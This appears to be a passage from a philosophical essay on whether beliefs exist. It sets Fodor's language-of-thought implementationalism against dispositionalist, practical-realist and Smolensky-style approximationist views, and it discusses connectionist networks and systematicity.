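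The need is especially pressing for anyone who argues that folk psychology is false and that "belief" therefore refers to nothing. Falsity and reference are semantic notions too, so an eliminativist who denies that sentences, as well as minds, have content will have to find another way to state that argument.

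## The case that beliefs are implemented in neural structure

Jerry Fodor wrote that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". He did not expect it to happen. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he argued that there is no decisive reason to doubt that very many explanations by belief and desire are literally true, and he specified what a science would need to contain to bear them out. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote his conditions. A psychology endorses beliefs and desires if it posits states that meet all three:

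1. They are semantically evaluable, which means that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied.
2. They have causal powers.
3. The generalizations implicit in commonsense psychology are largely true of them.

Fodor offers this as a stipulation, but it answers the question on which the argument for elimination stalled, which was how much of folk psychology a state must fit to count as a belief. His answer is "most of it", so he can concede that people are wrong about some of what beliefs do, as Dalton was about atoms. The conditions also exclude the barometer wired to an awning, which arguably meets the first two but not the third. Philosophers have recently applied the same conditions to software agents built on language models.

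Chairs and Picasso prints exist although no science mentions them, so it may seem odd to require that a science mention beliefs. Jones and colleagues answer on Fodor's behalf that beliefs matter because they explain behaviour. People still call one another phlegmatic, although nobody now thinks that phlegm has anything to do with it. Beliefs could survive in the same way, as a manner of speaking, but Fodor would probably not have thought their existence in that sense worth defending.

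### Sentences in the head

Fodor proposes that these states are mental sentences. According to the language of thought hypothesis, which he introduced in 1975, people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of mental words for whales and mammals, which combine into a mental sentence meaning that whales are mammals. On this view, belief and desire are different relations to such sentences, so a farmer who wants rain and a woman who expects it could have the same sentence in their heads and use it differently. As Crane explains in *The Language of Thought*, supporters hold that a person with a belief literally has a sentence with that content "written" in her head.

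Mental sentences would meet the first condition because sentences can be true or false, and the second because each one is a physical thing that can cause others. The third condition is harder to meet, since the causal relations between sentences have to follow the logical ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, show how this could work with a machine that writes "P" whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The machine reacts only to the shapes of the symbols, but whatever it writes is true if the original expression was. Another rule could take "P" and "if P then Q" and write "Q". A mind with that rule would obey the law about belief that Churchland compared with a law of physics.

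The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* presents the hypothesis as a way to explain how a physical object such as a brain could produce rational thought and behaviour. This explanatory aim is the hypothesis's main attraction.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also specify what it would take for a brain to contain such sentences. There has to be a mapping $F$ from expressions to physical states, and it has to preserve the way that complex expressions are built from simple ones:

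$$F[P \,\&\, Q] = R\big(F[P],\, F[Q]\big)$$

Here $F[P]$ is the physical state that encodes P, and $R$ is the physical relation that encodes "and". The rule applies twice to "(A & B) & C", so the relation between the states for A and B must be the same as the relation between the states for "A & B" and C, or at least function in the same way. The states do not have to be next to each other in space, but the physical properties that encode the structure must also cause the system's behaviour. A brain would not have a language of thought in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense if an observer could read sentences off it but nothing the brain did depended on them.

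None of this explains how a mental word gets its meaning, and the first condition makes that hard to explain. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different liquid that looks like water. Oscar lives on Earth and has an atom-for-atom replica on Twin Earth. When Oscar thinks "water is wet", his thought is true if H₂O is wet. His twin's thought is true if XYZ is wet. Their brains are the same, but the contents of their beliefs seem to differ, so brains alone do not determine content.

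Fodor accepted this for the sake of argument, but he thought science should classify states by their causal powers, and that the twins' states have the same ones. If Oscar asked for water on Twin Earth, he would get XYZ too. Fodor therefore proposed that psychologists use "narrow content", which the twins share. The narrow content of a thought is a function that takes a context and gives the thought's ordinary content in that context. On Earth it gives a content about H₂O, and on Twin Earth one about XYZ.

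Jones and colleagues suspect that narrow contents fail Fodor's own test. A narrow content is true or false only relative to a context, so it may not be semantically evaluable, and they doubt that the generalizations of common sense are largely true of it. They also find Fodor's argument for classifying mental states this way unconvincing, and argue that without it Twin Earth poses no threat to commonsense psychology.

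A simpler response is to distinguish the vehicle of a belief from what gives the belief its content. A ten-pound note in a wallet is worth ten pounds because of facts about a bank. Similarly, the vehicle of Oscar's belief could be in his head even if its content depends partly on the local rivers. This preserves implementationalism, but it means researchers may be unable to tell what a state is about by examining a brain or a network on its own.

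### John loves Mary, and Mary loves John

Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument for a language of thought starts from systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist may know how to say "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", because she learns each phrase separately. Native speakers don't have gaps like this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thinkers don't either. If thoughts are built like sentences, this is easy to explain, because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals without language, and doubt that anyone will find one that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but cannot learn to choose a triangle larger than a square.

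The systematicity argument is about which thoughts people can have, not which they believe. John may believe that he loves Mary without believing that she loves him. So even if systematicity shows that the vehicles of thought have parts, showing that some of those vehicles are beliefs requires a further argument.

Fodor and Pylyshyn think that networks have trouble with systematicity. A network might have one node for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John". The words are only labels on the researcher's diagram, and the network would run the same way if someone swapped them. Nothing about the first node guarantees that the network will also have the second.

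Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that distributed representation doesn't help. If a node is a pattern over many units, it has parts, but those parts need not mean anything, whereas "John" is a meaningful part of "John loves Mary". They also consider splitting the thought into features such as John-as-lover and Mary-as-beloved. If these features are basic, John-as-lover is no more closely related to John-as-beloved than to any other feature, so a network could have one without the other.

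People who hope that networks will replace symbols therefore face a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* restates. Either networks cannot explain systematicity and so are inadequate as a theory of the mind, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought and so are not an alternative to one.

The claim that networks cannot explain systematicity has fared badly. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that it assumes networks have no structured representations, although researchers had made numerous attempts to build them in. Smolensky's tensor product representations, which bind each element to its role, are one example. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, report two more objections. David Chalmers pointed out in 1993 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument relies on basic features that networks keep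 when they implement symbol systems. If the argument worked, it would show that symbol systems lack systematicity whenever they run on a network, which nobody accepts. Robert Hadley observed in 1997 that symbol systems do not guarantee systematicity either, because someone could program one to lack it. A programmer could, for instance, stop the machine with the tape from ever writing "Mary" before "loves".

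A test described by the philosopher Gareth Evans can be used to check whether networks are systematic in practice. A language with ten names and ten predicates has a hundred simple sentences. One speaker might know what each of the twenty words contributes to a sentence's meaning, while another has memorized the meanings of all hundred sentences. They will behave alike until someone introduces an eleventh name in a single new sentence. The first speaker can then understand the new name with the other nine predicates, but the second cannot.

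Machine learning now uses tests much like this one. Russin and colleagues argue that contemporary networks have plausibly met this part of the challenge, though many still fall short. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have no built-in rules and no built-in sensitivity to the parts of a sentence. Russin and colleagues credit the progress to architecture that favours solutions built from reusable parts and to metalearning, in which a network learns how to learn. The experiment in which McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer suggests that training can give networks roughly the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they lacked.

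Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that such a network displays systematicity without explaining it, because nothing in its design made the result inevitable. That distinction is fair, and it is one reason why good performance alone does not settle the matter. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the network models of the time met the challenge. But Hadley's point applies here too. A symbol system is systematic only if nobody has programmed gaps into it, and defenders of symbol systems have to explain why minds have no such gaps. If they can appeal to evolution or upbringing, it is hard to see why defenders of networks can't appeal to training.

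The other half of the dilemma does not threaten beliefs. If a network implemented mental sentences, and some of these played the role of beliefs, implementationalists would be right. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not object to networks as implementations, but they think psychologists could then learn little from them. Quantum mechanics also describes processes that implement thought, but it hardly constrains psychology. They add that nobody who models molecules claims to have a new geology that does away with rocks and rivers.

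McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that not every implementation is "mere". Someone who already knows the rules of chess will learn nothing about strategy from the material of the pieces, but someone working out the rules by watching could learn a lot from the pieces. The front-row pieces all have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. Psychologists are in the observer's position, because they don't already know the rules of the mind. If a language model turns out to implement the structure of sentences, they can ask which grammatical operations it uses, and whether it could learn them from text alone or needed some of them built in.

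McGrath and Russin also think that Fodor and Pylyshyn use "implementation" in two senses. A network can count as an implementation by roughly matching a theory of the mind, but psychologists would have nothing to learn from it only if it matched a complete theory they already had. They almost never have such a theory. This seems right, though it also exposes implementationalists to an objection. If researchers have to revise a theory to fit the network, an opponent can say that the network implements something else, which the old theory described only approximately.

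### The same belief in different brains

Implementationalists can allow that the woman with the umbrella and her neighbour both believe that it will rain even though their brains are in different types of state. Most philosophers accept that mental states are multiply realizable, meaning that physically different systems could have the same mental state. Defenders of the stronger claim that this actually happens give controversial examples from neural plasticity (the brain's ability to reorganize itself) and from evolution, which sometimes produces similar abilities in different ways.

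In McGrath and Russin's chess example, people can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand, or on a computer, so a pawn is defined by its starting position and moves, not by any physical property. But in every game each pawn is still a particular thing, whether a piece of wood, a coconut or a pattern in the computer's memory. Implementationalists likewise hold that in each believer some structure carries a belief's content and plays its causal role, though the structure may differ between people, or in one person before and after a stroke.

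One person's brain may also implement different kinds of belief in different ways. *Belief and Knowledge* treats memories of facts and memories of events as distinct kinds of belief that rely on partly separate brain networks.

Fodor concluded from multiple realizability that psychology is autonomous. McGrath and Russin agree that it is autonomous in the sense that psychological categories are not neural categories, but they deny that psychologists can therefore ignore the brain. Similarly, a game's wooden pieces are evidence about its rules, even though the game could have been played with coconuts.

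There has to be some limit on what counts as a realization. If any pattern would do, an observer could count a bucket of sand as believing that it will rain, by matching some arrangement of the grains to each step of the woman's reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn's causal requirement helps exclude this, because the arrangement the observer picks out has none of the effects that a belief about rain would have.

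### Industrial-grade realism

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls the strong form of implementationalism "industrial-grade realism", adapting a phrase of Dennett's. He finds it in Fodor, and more recently in Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. It consists of four theses:

- *Presence*: someone who believes that P normally has a representation with the content P somewhere in her mind.
- *Discreteness*: apart from marginal cases, that representation is either in a given system of the mind or not in it.
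- *Kinematics*: rational actions result from beliefs and desires that interact causally because of their particular contents.
- *Specificity*: a rational action results from certain beliefs and desires, and not from others that are logically very close to them.

The word "normally" in the first thesis allows for tacit beliefs. The woman presumably believes that there are fewer than a million people in her kitchen, but we need not suppose that she has stored a sentence with that content.

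Schwitzgebel prefers a dispositional account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines dispositionalism broadly as the view that having an attitude is just having certain dispositions. Early versions, from when behaviourism dominated psychology, covered only observable behaviour. Schwitzgebel also includes feelings and patterns of thought. On his view, to believe there is beer in the fridge is, among other things, to go to the fridge when one wants a beer, to say there is some when asked, and not to be surprised on finding it. He compares belief to a personality trait. An extravert tends to enjoy parties and to talk a lot in company, but nobody thinks her brain contains a switch for extraversion. She is an extravert to the extent that she fits the profile, and a person likewise believes something to the extent that they have the dispositions that go with that belief.

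The comparison works best for in-between cases, where someone fits only part of the profile. Suppose a professor sincerely says that women and men are equally intelligent, and can defend this with good evidence. Yet he is a little surprised whenever a woman in his seminar makes a clever remark, and he is slower to hire women for demanding jobs. Schwitzgebel can say that the professor believes what he says in some respects and not in others, and that there is no further fact to discover. An industrial-grade realist who accepts discreteness has to hold that the representation is either there or not, unless she classes the case as marginal.

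Forgetting causes similar problems. A man who is gradually forgetting an old classmate's name may recognize it in a list but fail to produce it when he sees her, and a week later he may fail at both. It seems arbitrary to pick one moment when he stopped believing this was her name.

The fourth thesis faces a different difficulty. The woman might take her umbrella because she believes that it will rain, that it will probably rain this afternoon, or that she will get wet without an umbrella. Folk psychology does sometimes distinguish between possible causes, as it did when Alice went to her office to send e-mail and not to talk to her assistant. But ordinary people have no opinion about which of several nearly equivalent beliefs caused the woman to take her umbrella, and the realist seems committed to there being an answer.

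Realists have good replies to some of this. Mandelbaum explains implicit bias as the result of contradictory beliefs. On his account, the professor has stored both the claim that women and men are equally intelligent and its negation, and the situation determines which is activated. The discreteness thesis allows this because it applies to each system within the mind separately. Realists can explain forgetting by distinguishing storage from retrieval. Like a letter that is either in the house or not, a belief is either stored or not, even if its owner can find it only on some days. Realists can also explain hesitation by saying that representations carry degrees of confidence.

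These replies show that in-between behaviour does not rule out discrete representations. But they also make the theses hard to test by behaviour, since a realist can explain almost any mixture of dispositions by positing another stored sentence or another failure of retrieval. A dispositionalist describes the mixture accurately but does not say what produced it. Choosing between these accounts in a particular case requires evidence about internal states.

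Schwitzgebel thinks realists face an uncomfortable choice. They can accept all four theses, which he considers a risky bet on an old-fashioned picture of the mind. Or they can allow that the underlying representations are quite unlike "there is beer in the fridge", but then it is unclear how the belief caused anyone to go to the fridge. He expects a weaker position in between to have both problems. Mandelbaum takes the first option. He thinks the evidence for a language of thought has grown, and that even insects may have one. He doubts that deep learning, the method behind current large networks, is a model of the human mind at all.

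Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that his bet on the science makes dispositionalism true. If brains turned out to contain mental sentences, he would accept that these implement people's beliefs but still refuse to define belief in terms of them. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* he argues that where the world has no sharp boundaries and plausible criteria conflict, philosophers may choose between accounts on practical grounds. He recommends his own partly because it directs attention to how people live and act, which he thinks is what we should care about. This is a reasonable way to choose a definition, but it can't settle whether the professor has one stored representation, two or none.

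### Are beliefs states of the brain at all?

Lynne Rudder Baker rejects an assumption that Fodor shares with the eliminativists. She calls it the Standard View, on which the attitudes, if there are any, are particular brain states, or are constituted by or realized in them (Baker 1995, *Explaining Attitudes*, quoted in Von Eckardt and Poland 2000, *In Defense of the Standard View*). Fodor thinks that suitable brain states exist and eliminativists think that they don't, but both think that the existence of beliefs depends on whether there are such states.

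Baker's alternative is practical realism. In *Belief without reification*, a chapter of the same book, she holds that believing something is an irreducible fact about a person, not about a part of her brain or an immaterial soul. In Von Eckardt and Poland's summary, a person has an attitude if and only if certain counterfactuals are true of her. For the woman who expects rain, one such counterfactual might be that she would have left her umbrella at home if the forecast had been good.

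Baker thinks philosophers accept the Standard View largely because they assume beliefs could not causally explain behaviour unless they were brain states. She considers this idea of causal explanation too restrictive. She proposes a general test based on explanations that succeed in science and everyday life, and argues that explanations citing beliefs pass it easily.

Beliefs can be compared to debts. If a man sells his car because he is in debt, the debt explains the sale, and he would have kept the car if he had owed nothing. But the debt depends on contracts, banks and what he has signed, so nobody would look for it in his body. If beliefs are like debts in this respect, a neuroscientist who fails to find them in the brain has not shown that they don't exist.

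Von Eckardt and Poland defend the Standard View. The most obvious reply on its behalf is that counterfactuals need an explanation. If a glass would break when dropped, something about its structure makes this so, and if the woman would take her umbrella on a rainy day, something about her presumably makes that so too. Even the debt affects the man's behaviour only because he knows about it, which again raises the question of what his knowing consists in. The reply is strong, but it shows only that the brain has some structure that accounts for the counterfactuals, not that one part of that structure corresponds to one belief. Baker can accept that the woman needs a brain to believe anything while denying that any particular state of it is her belief.

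The Standard View also does not require a language of thought. A state can realize a belief, and meet Fodor's three conditions, without containing anything like a sentence. Someone could therefore reject the language of thought, and even the specificity thesis, and still be an implementationalist.

### What would count as finding a belief

Implementationalists and dispositionalists can agree about everything the woman is disposed to do. She takes her umbrella, answers "yes" when someone asks whether it will rain, brings in the washing, and would be surprised to see the sun. The two sides can still disagree about why these dispositions go together. If a single structure implements her belief, the dispositions have a common cause, whereas if belief is only like extraversion, they may have many causes that usually occur together.

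An experimenter with complete access to her brain could look for the common cause. Removing the right structure should weaken all of these dispositions at once, except where she has some other reason for them, without changing her belief about the time of her train. Adding such a structure to someone who lacks it should produce all of them, including responses the experimenter never tried to produce. It should also combine with whatever else the person wants and believes, so that a farmer who acquired it would leave his hay in the barn. A structure that did all this would meet Fodor's conditions well enough that it would be strange to deny it was a belief.

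The opposite result would look like Evans's memorizer. Suppose one change stopped the woman from saying that it would rain but did not affect whether she took her umbrella, another did the reverse, and no change affected both. If the same were true of most of her ordinary beliefs, each disposition would have its own cause and no structure would be the belief. That would refute implementationalism about her. It would also count against Fodor, who wanted beliefs to be causes in a respectable science. It would not refute Schwitzgebel or Baker, since the dispositions and counterfactuals would remain.

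Common sense might not even require each belief to be a separate cause in the head. *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* proposes that people understand one another holistically and without words, and divide that understanding into separate beliefs only because they have to put it into sentences. If so, people describe one belief as the cause of one action because they need to communicate, and doing so doesn't commit them to separate causes in the head.

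A few failed searches would not refute implementationalism. A brain might store the same content twice, so that removing one copy changes nothing, or the structure might be a pattern that nobody has thought to look for. But if an implementationalist can always appeal to these possibilities, no experiment could test her claim. She needs to say beforehand which beliefs she expects to find in which system, what kinds of pattern would count, and how many unrelated beliefs an intervention may disturb before she abandons the view. Fodor's third condition also lacks a threshold, because he never says how much of folk psychology has to be true of a state for it to be "largely" true.

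## The case for keeping beliefs as approximations

Fodor left open how much error folk psychology can contain. Moderatists assume that it is partly wrong about what goes on in people's heads, and they try to specify where it works, how well, and why.

"Moderatism" is a descriptive label here, not the name of an established school. The closest named position is Smolensky's limitivism, a view within connectionism, which tries to explain the mind using networks. Despite the word "moderate", "moderate eliminative connectionism" is a form of eliminativism whose supporters expect symbolic theories of the mind to disappear gradually.

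### Concepts and what lies beneath them

Smolensky starts from the difference between following instructions and having a skill. Someone who has just learned the rules of a foreign grammar applies them one at a time, in words, whereas a native speaker produces the right form at once and often cannot state any rule. He attributes the beginner's performance to a "conscious rule interpreter" and the native speaker's to an "intuitive processor". He thinks the intuitive processor is responsible for perception, practised movement, fluent speech and nearly everything else people do skilfully.

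Cognitive scientists traditionally assumed that the intuitive processor also follows rules, but unconsciously, and that these rules use the concepts people have when they think about the task. Smolensky calls a description in those concepts a conceptual-level description. He places a subconceptual level beneath it, made up of individual units and their connections. Concepts have distributed representations at this level, and it can be hard to say in ordinary words what a single unit represents. In one model of English verbs, a unit might stand for a rounded sound that comes after a front sound and before a back one.

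Smolensky's main hypothesis is that any workable description of the intuitive processor at the conceptual level will be incomplete, informal or only approximate. The processor's units, however, obey exact laws.

Smolensky illustrates this with Zenon Pylyshyn's suggestion that one could find a network's representation of coffee by taking its representation of a cup with coffee and subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee. Smolensky points out that the remainder would include features such as brown liquid with curved sides and brown liquid touching porcelain, so it would represent coffee in the context of a cup. Starting from a can with coffee, or a man with coffee, would give a different pattern. These patterns resemble one another, and Smolensky thinks the resemblance explains why they have similar effects on what the network does next. The network therefore has something that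 works almost like a symbol for coffee, although no single pattern is that symbol.

If beliefs are like this, the belief that there is coffee in the cup and the belief that there is coffee on the carpet do not share an identical part. The state for "coffee" varies with context, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's mapping from expressions to physical states could hold only approximately.

### How soft constraints can look like rules

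Smolensky describes each connection as a soft constraint. A positive connection from one unit to another means that if the first is active, the second should be active too, though other connections can outweigh it. Unlike a hard rule such as "if P and Q, then P", a soft constraint has no consequences on its own, only in combination with all the others. Adding constraints can therefore overturn a conclusion the network would otherwise have reached.

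Riley and Smolensky built a network that answered questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Some units represented the state of the circuit, such as whether the current had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Others, called knowledge atoms, each represented a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. Whatever information the network had about Ohm's law was spread over many of these atoms, and the law itself was not written down anywhere in the network.

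The network looked for the state with the highest harmony, a number that measures how well a state satisfies all the soft constraints together. The units changed their values partly at random, and a parameter called the temperature controlled how random they were. In networks of this type, the probability of a state $s$ after the network has settled at temperature $T$ is proportional to

$$e^{H(s)/T},$$

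where $H(s)$ is the harmony of the state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer has a harmony of 3 and the only serious rival, which violates Ohm's law, has a harmony of 1. The probability of the correct answer is then $1/(1+e^{-2/T})$. This is 73 per cent at a temperature of 2, 88 per cent at 1, and 99.97 per cent at 0.25. As the temperature falls towards zero, the network comes to obey Ohm's law almost without exception, even though every constraint in it is still soft.

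Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network provably reached the correct answer. It also settled the parts of the answer in nearly the same order as a conventional program applying rules. With less time, it made more mistakes. When the question contained contradictory information, the network settled on a state that satisfied as many of the laws as possible, whereas a simple logical system would have deduced anything from the contradiction. Smolensky compares the network to a quantum system that looks Newtonian under the right conditions.

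Smolensky, Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton developed a network about rooms. They asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features and computed the connections from the answers. When given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network settled on a state in which the room also had a coffee cup and a coffee pot but no fireplace or computer. It had no unit for kitchens. An observer could say it had a schema for kitchens, meaning a stored bundle of facts about what a typical kitchen contains, but this schema was just the shape of the harmony function around one combination of features. Smolensky allows that such descriptions may be only metaphorical, though he thinks they help people understand a complicated system.

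These networks show that soft constraints can produce rule-like behaviour, but not that they do so in people. Riley and Smolensky built the knowledge of circuits into their network by hand. Neither network has desires, so at most they model how a person might draw conclusions, not how beliefs and desires together lead to action.

### Refinement

In his reply to the more than twenty commentaries published with his article, Smolensky defined his terms more precisely. He asked how a lower-level theory, such as one about units and connections, could relate to a higher-level theory, such as one about symbols.

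- The lower-level theory might implement the higher-level one. Any system that exactly obeys the lower-level theory is then guaranteed to obey the higher-level one exactly as well, as a computer obeys a program that someone has compiled for it. Those who think networks are related to symbolic theories in this way are implementationalists.
- There might be no systematic relation between the two, apart from accidental coincidences. The higher-level theory then explains nothing. This is the eliminativist position.
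- The lower-level theory might refine the higher-level one. It then follows from the lower-level theory that the higher-level one holds approximately under certain conditions. Limitivists accept this, and Smolensky is one of them.

Some commentators who leaned towards implementationalism took Smolensky for an eliminativist, and at least one who leaned towards eliminativism took him for an implementationalist. They all assumed that these are the only two viable views, an assumption he called the "Extremist Fallacy".

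His definition of implementation is stricter than anything Fodor required of beliefs, so an implementationalist about beliefs can accept that folk psychology is inexact. Moderatists disagree with implementationalists mainly because they do not expect each belief to correspond to an identifiable structure that stays the same across contexts.

Smolensky defends approximate theories with what he calls the Principle of Approximate Explanation. If a lower-level theory implies that the laws of a higher-level theory hold approximately in certain circumstances, people may use the higher-level theory to explain what happens in those circumstances. Smolensky thinks this will usually be the only explanation they have, because people can explain the phenomenon directly from the lower-level laws only in very special cases.

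This principle is reasonable, but it applies only if the approximation follows from the lower-level theory. Physicists can derive Newtonian mechanics from relativity for low speeds, but nobody has derived folk psychology from a theory of neurons or networks. The 2026 experiments by McCoy and colleagues test such an approximation for symbols, and Smolensky himself later argued for one for belief. Without such a derivation, the principle explains only how using belief talk in science could be justified.

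### Where the approximation should hold

Kinetic energy shows what a well-understood approximation looks like. For a body of mass $m$ and speed $v$, Newtonian mechanics gives $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. The correct value according to special relativity is

$$(\gamma-1)\,mc^2,\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The table gives both values as multiples of $mc^2$.

| Speed | Newtonian value | Relativistic value | Newtonian value is too low by |
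|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 0.0000500 | 0.0000500 | 0.0075% |
| 0.1c | 0.00500 | 0.00504 | 0.75% |
| 0.5c | 0.125 | 0.155 | 19% |
| 0.9c | 0.405 | 1.294 | 69% |

At low speeds, the relative error of the Newtonian formula is close to $\tfrac{3}{4}(v/c)^2$. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, it is less than one part in a hundred trillion. An engineer who knows the speed can therefore tell in advance whether the formula is accurate enough.

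A moderatist about belief needs a quantity that determines how accurate descriptions in terms of belief are, as $v/c$ does for Newtonian mechanics. Smolensky mentions that a symbolic description becomes more accurate as the number of units grows, as the network has more time to settle or to learn, and as the stored patterns overlap less.

Overlap is the easiest of these to calculate. When the patterns for rain and the car in the three-unit network were similar, their overlap (the sum of the products of their corresponding units, divided by 9) was eight ninths, and learning about the car reduced the response to rain by that fraction. With the network's learning rule, adding or removing one item always changes the response to another in proportion to their overlap.

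Random patterns over $N$ units typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. If a network stores $M$ such patterns, the small disturbances from these overlaps add up to about $\sqrt{M/N}$. A network with 10,000 units and 100 stored items has disturbances of about 0.1 in responses of size 1, so saying that it stores 100 separate items is a good approximation. If the same network stores 10,000 items, the disturbances are as large as the responses, and the description is useless.

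The contents of people's beliefs are not random, and as we saw, useful generalization depends on similar things having similar patterns. If human memory is at all like these networks, treating beliefs as separate should work well when their contents are unrelated and badly when they are closely related. For example, it should be easy to change a woman's belief about the rain without changing her belief about the capital of France, but harder to change it without affecting her expectations about the wind.

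The circuit network also suggests that folk psychology should be most accurate when people have time to think, their information is consistent, and the situation is familiar. A woman who has heard the forecast and is about to leave the house meets all three conditions. The constraints conflict for Schwitzgebel's professor, who says that women and men are equally intelligent but reacts as if they were not. The man who is slowly forgetting a classmate's name responds differently in different contexts. In both of these cases, a moderatist would expect the question "does this person believe it or not?" to have no good answer.

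Folk psychology should also approximate conscious reasoning well. Smolensky thinks that when people deliberately apply a memorized rule, a pattern representing the rule has to stay active throughout. A conceptual-level description is then a good approximation. Someone who works out from a timetable that she has missed her connection should fit the laws of folk psychology more closely than someone who swerves to avoid a cyclist.

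Children's past-tense verbs show how describing knowledge as stored facts can fail. Many young children say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed" or "wented", and later return to "went". If a child had simply stored the fact that the past tense of "go" is "went", it would be odd for her to lose it by learning more English. Smolensky explains the change with a network model by Rumelhart and McClelland. At first the child knows only a few verbs, most of them irregular, and the network's connections produce "went". As she learns many regular verbs, the same connections also have to produce forms ending in "-ed", and their old settings no longer work well enough. Critics disputed this model, and there are other explanations, such as the child learning a general rule that temporarily takes precedence. But if the model is right, it is a mistake to look for the moment when she lost a particular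 piece of knowledge.

All this gives only a rough idea of where belief talk works, and nobody has a formula for how its errors grow. To get closer to one, moderatists would have to measure something like overlap or conflict independently, use it to predict which belief reports will fail, and test those predictions.

### What would a belief be?

Even if folk psychology is a good approximation, it is unclear what it approximates. Philosophers who want to keep talking about beliefs without requiring a separate inner structure for each one have given at least four answers.

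Daniel Dennett argues that beliefs are patterns. To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In 1991 Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing them one by one. Suppose a row of 1,000 squares, each black or white, alternates in colour except in ten places. Listing every colour takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes about 100 bits plus a few for the rule, because ten bits are enough to locate each exception. The pattern is therefore real, even though it is not strictly true that the squares alternate.

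Dennett therefore holds that a belief report can capture a real pattern in what people do and would do, despite some errors. Two observers could attribute somewhat different beliefs to the same person, each description with its own exceptions, and Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about who is right. The main difficulty is causation. Egan's robot, whose limbs Martian scientists control remotely, shows the same pattern of movements as a believer. Dennett can reply that the pattern belongs to the larger system that includes the Martians, but to explain why, he has to consider what produces the behaviour as well as the behaviour.

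Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested in 2005 that folk psychology is a model. Physicists use models of frictionless planes, and biologists use models in which a single predator eats a single kind of prey. Someone can use a model skillfully without having any particular opinion about how it relates to the world. One person might take the model of beliefs and desires as a picture of inner causes, while another might use it only to predict. This proposal would explain why children use folk psychology so well although nothing suggests they have views about the brain.

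Tim Crane defends a related view, that a person's outlook on the world is complicated and often indeterminate, and that we model it when we ascribe individual beliefs. For Crane the outlook is real, but its division into separate propositions belongs to the model. The model view suits moderatism well, since nobody expects a model to be accurate in every respect. But someone who calls folk psychology a model still has to say whether beliefs exist. Biologists think that the predators in their equations correspond to real animals, while physicists do not think that there are any frictionless planes, and beliefs could be more like either.

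Andy Clark argued in 1989 that a good higher-level explanation can group physically different mechanisms, and that talk of beliefs may do this even if it does not refer to separate inner causes. For example, cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying it, and curare paralyses the breathing muscles. These poisons share no mechanism, but "he died because someone poisoned him" is still a true and useful explanation. Similarly, a scientist who fully described two people's brains but never mentioned that both expected rain would miss what they have in common.

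On Clark's view, the real things are the similarity between the systems and the various mechanisms. This explains why belief talk would be worth keeping even after neuroscience was finished. The view does require the members of the group to have enough effects in common. "Jade" refers to two minerals, and a discovery about how one reacts to acid may not hold for the other. If beliefs were like this, generalizations about them would fail whenever the underlying differences mattered.

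Fictionalists think that talking about beliefs is something like make-believe. Kendall Walton gives the example of someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. There is no boot, but the remark gives correct information about where the town is. Similarly, fictionalists hold that when we talk as if people had statements in their heads, we convey something true about them, such as how they are likely to behave. On this view, the behaviour and whatever produces it are real, but beliefs are not. Fictionalists therefore agree with eliminativists about what exists and disagree only about whether to stop mentioning beliefs.

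Fictionalists also have to explain pretence without relying on beliefs and intentions. This is hard because pretending usually seems to involve intending to be understood in a certain way. Eliminativists could dismiss the usual self-refutation charge by saying that it assumed folk psychology, but a similar reply is harder for fictionalists to make here, because pretence is part of their own explanation of how belief talk works.

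### Does the middle position collapse?

The main objection to moderatism is that it differs from eliminativism in name only. Moderatists say that folk psychology is only approximately true, but such a theory is strictly false, so nothing exactly fits its description of beliefs. Moderatists may reply that the theory is useful, but eliminativists never denied this. The two sides would then agree about the brain, behaviour and the usefulness of belief talk, and the only difference would be that moderatists refuse to say there are no beliefs.

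Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, one of the commentaries on Smolensky, pressed this objection against symbolic theories. He thought folk psychology would face the same objection, but left that for another occasion. His example is caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier thought caused heat. Caloric theory belonged to a sophisticated research programme that made increasingly accurate predictions. Sadi Carnot still used it to study heat engines, and physicists still accept his conclusion that an ideal engine's efficiency depends only on the temperatures it works between. But they eventually explained heat by the motion of molecules and concluded that caloric doesn't exist. So a theory can be approximately right about a great deal even if the thing it posits doesn't exist.

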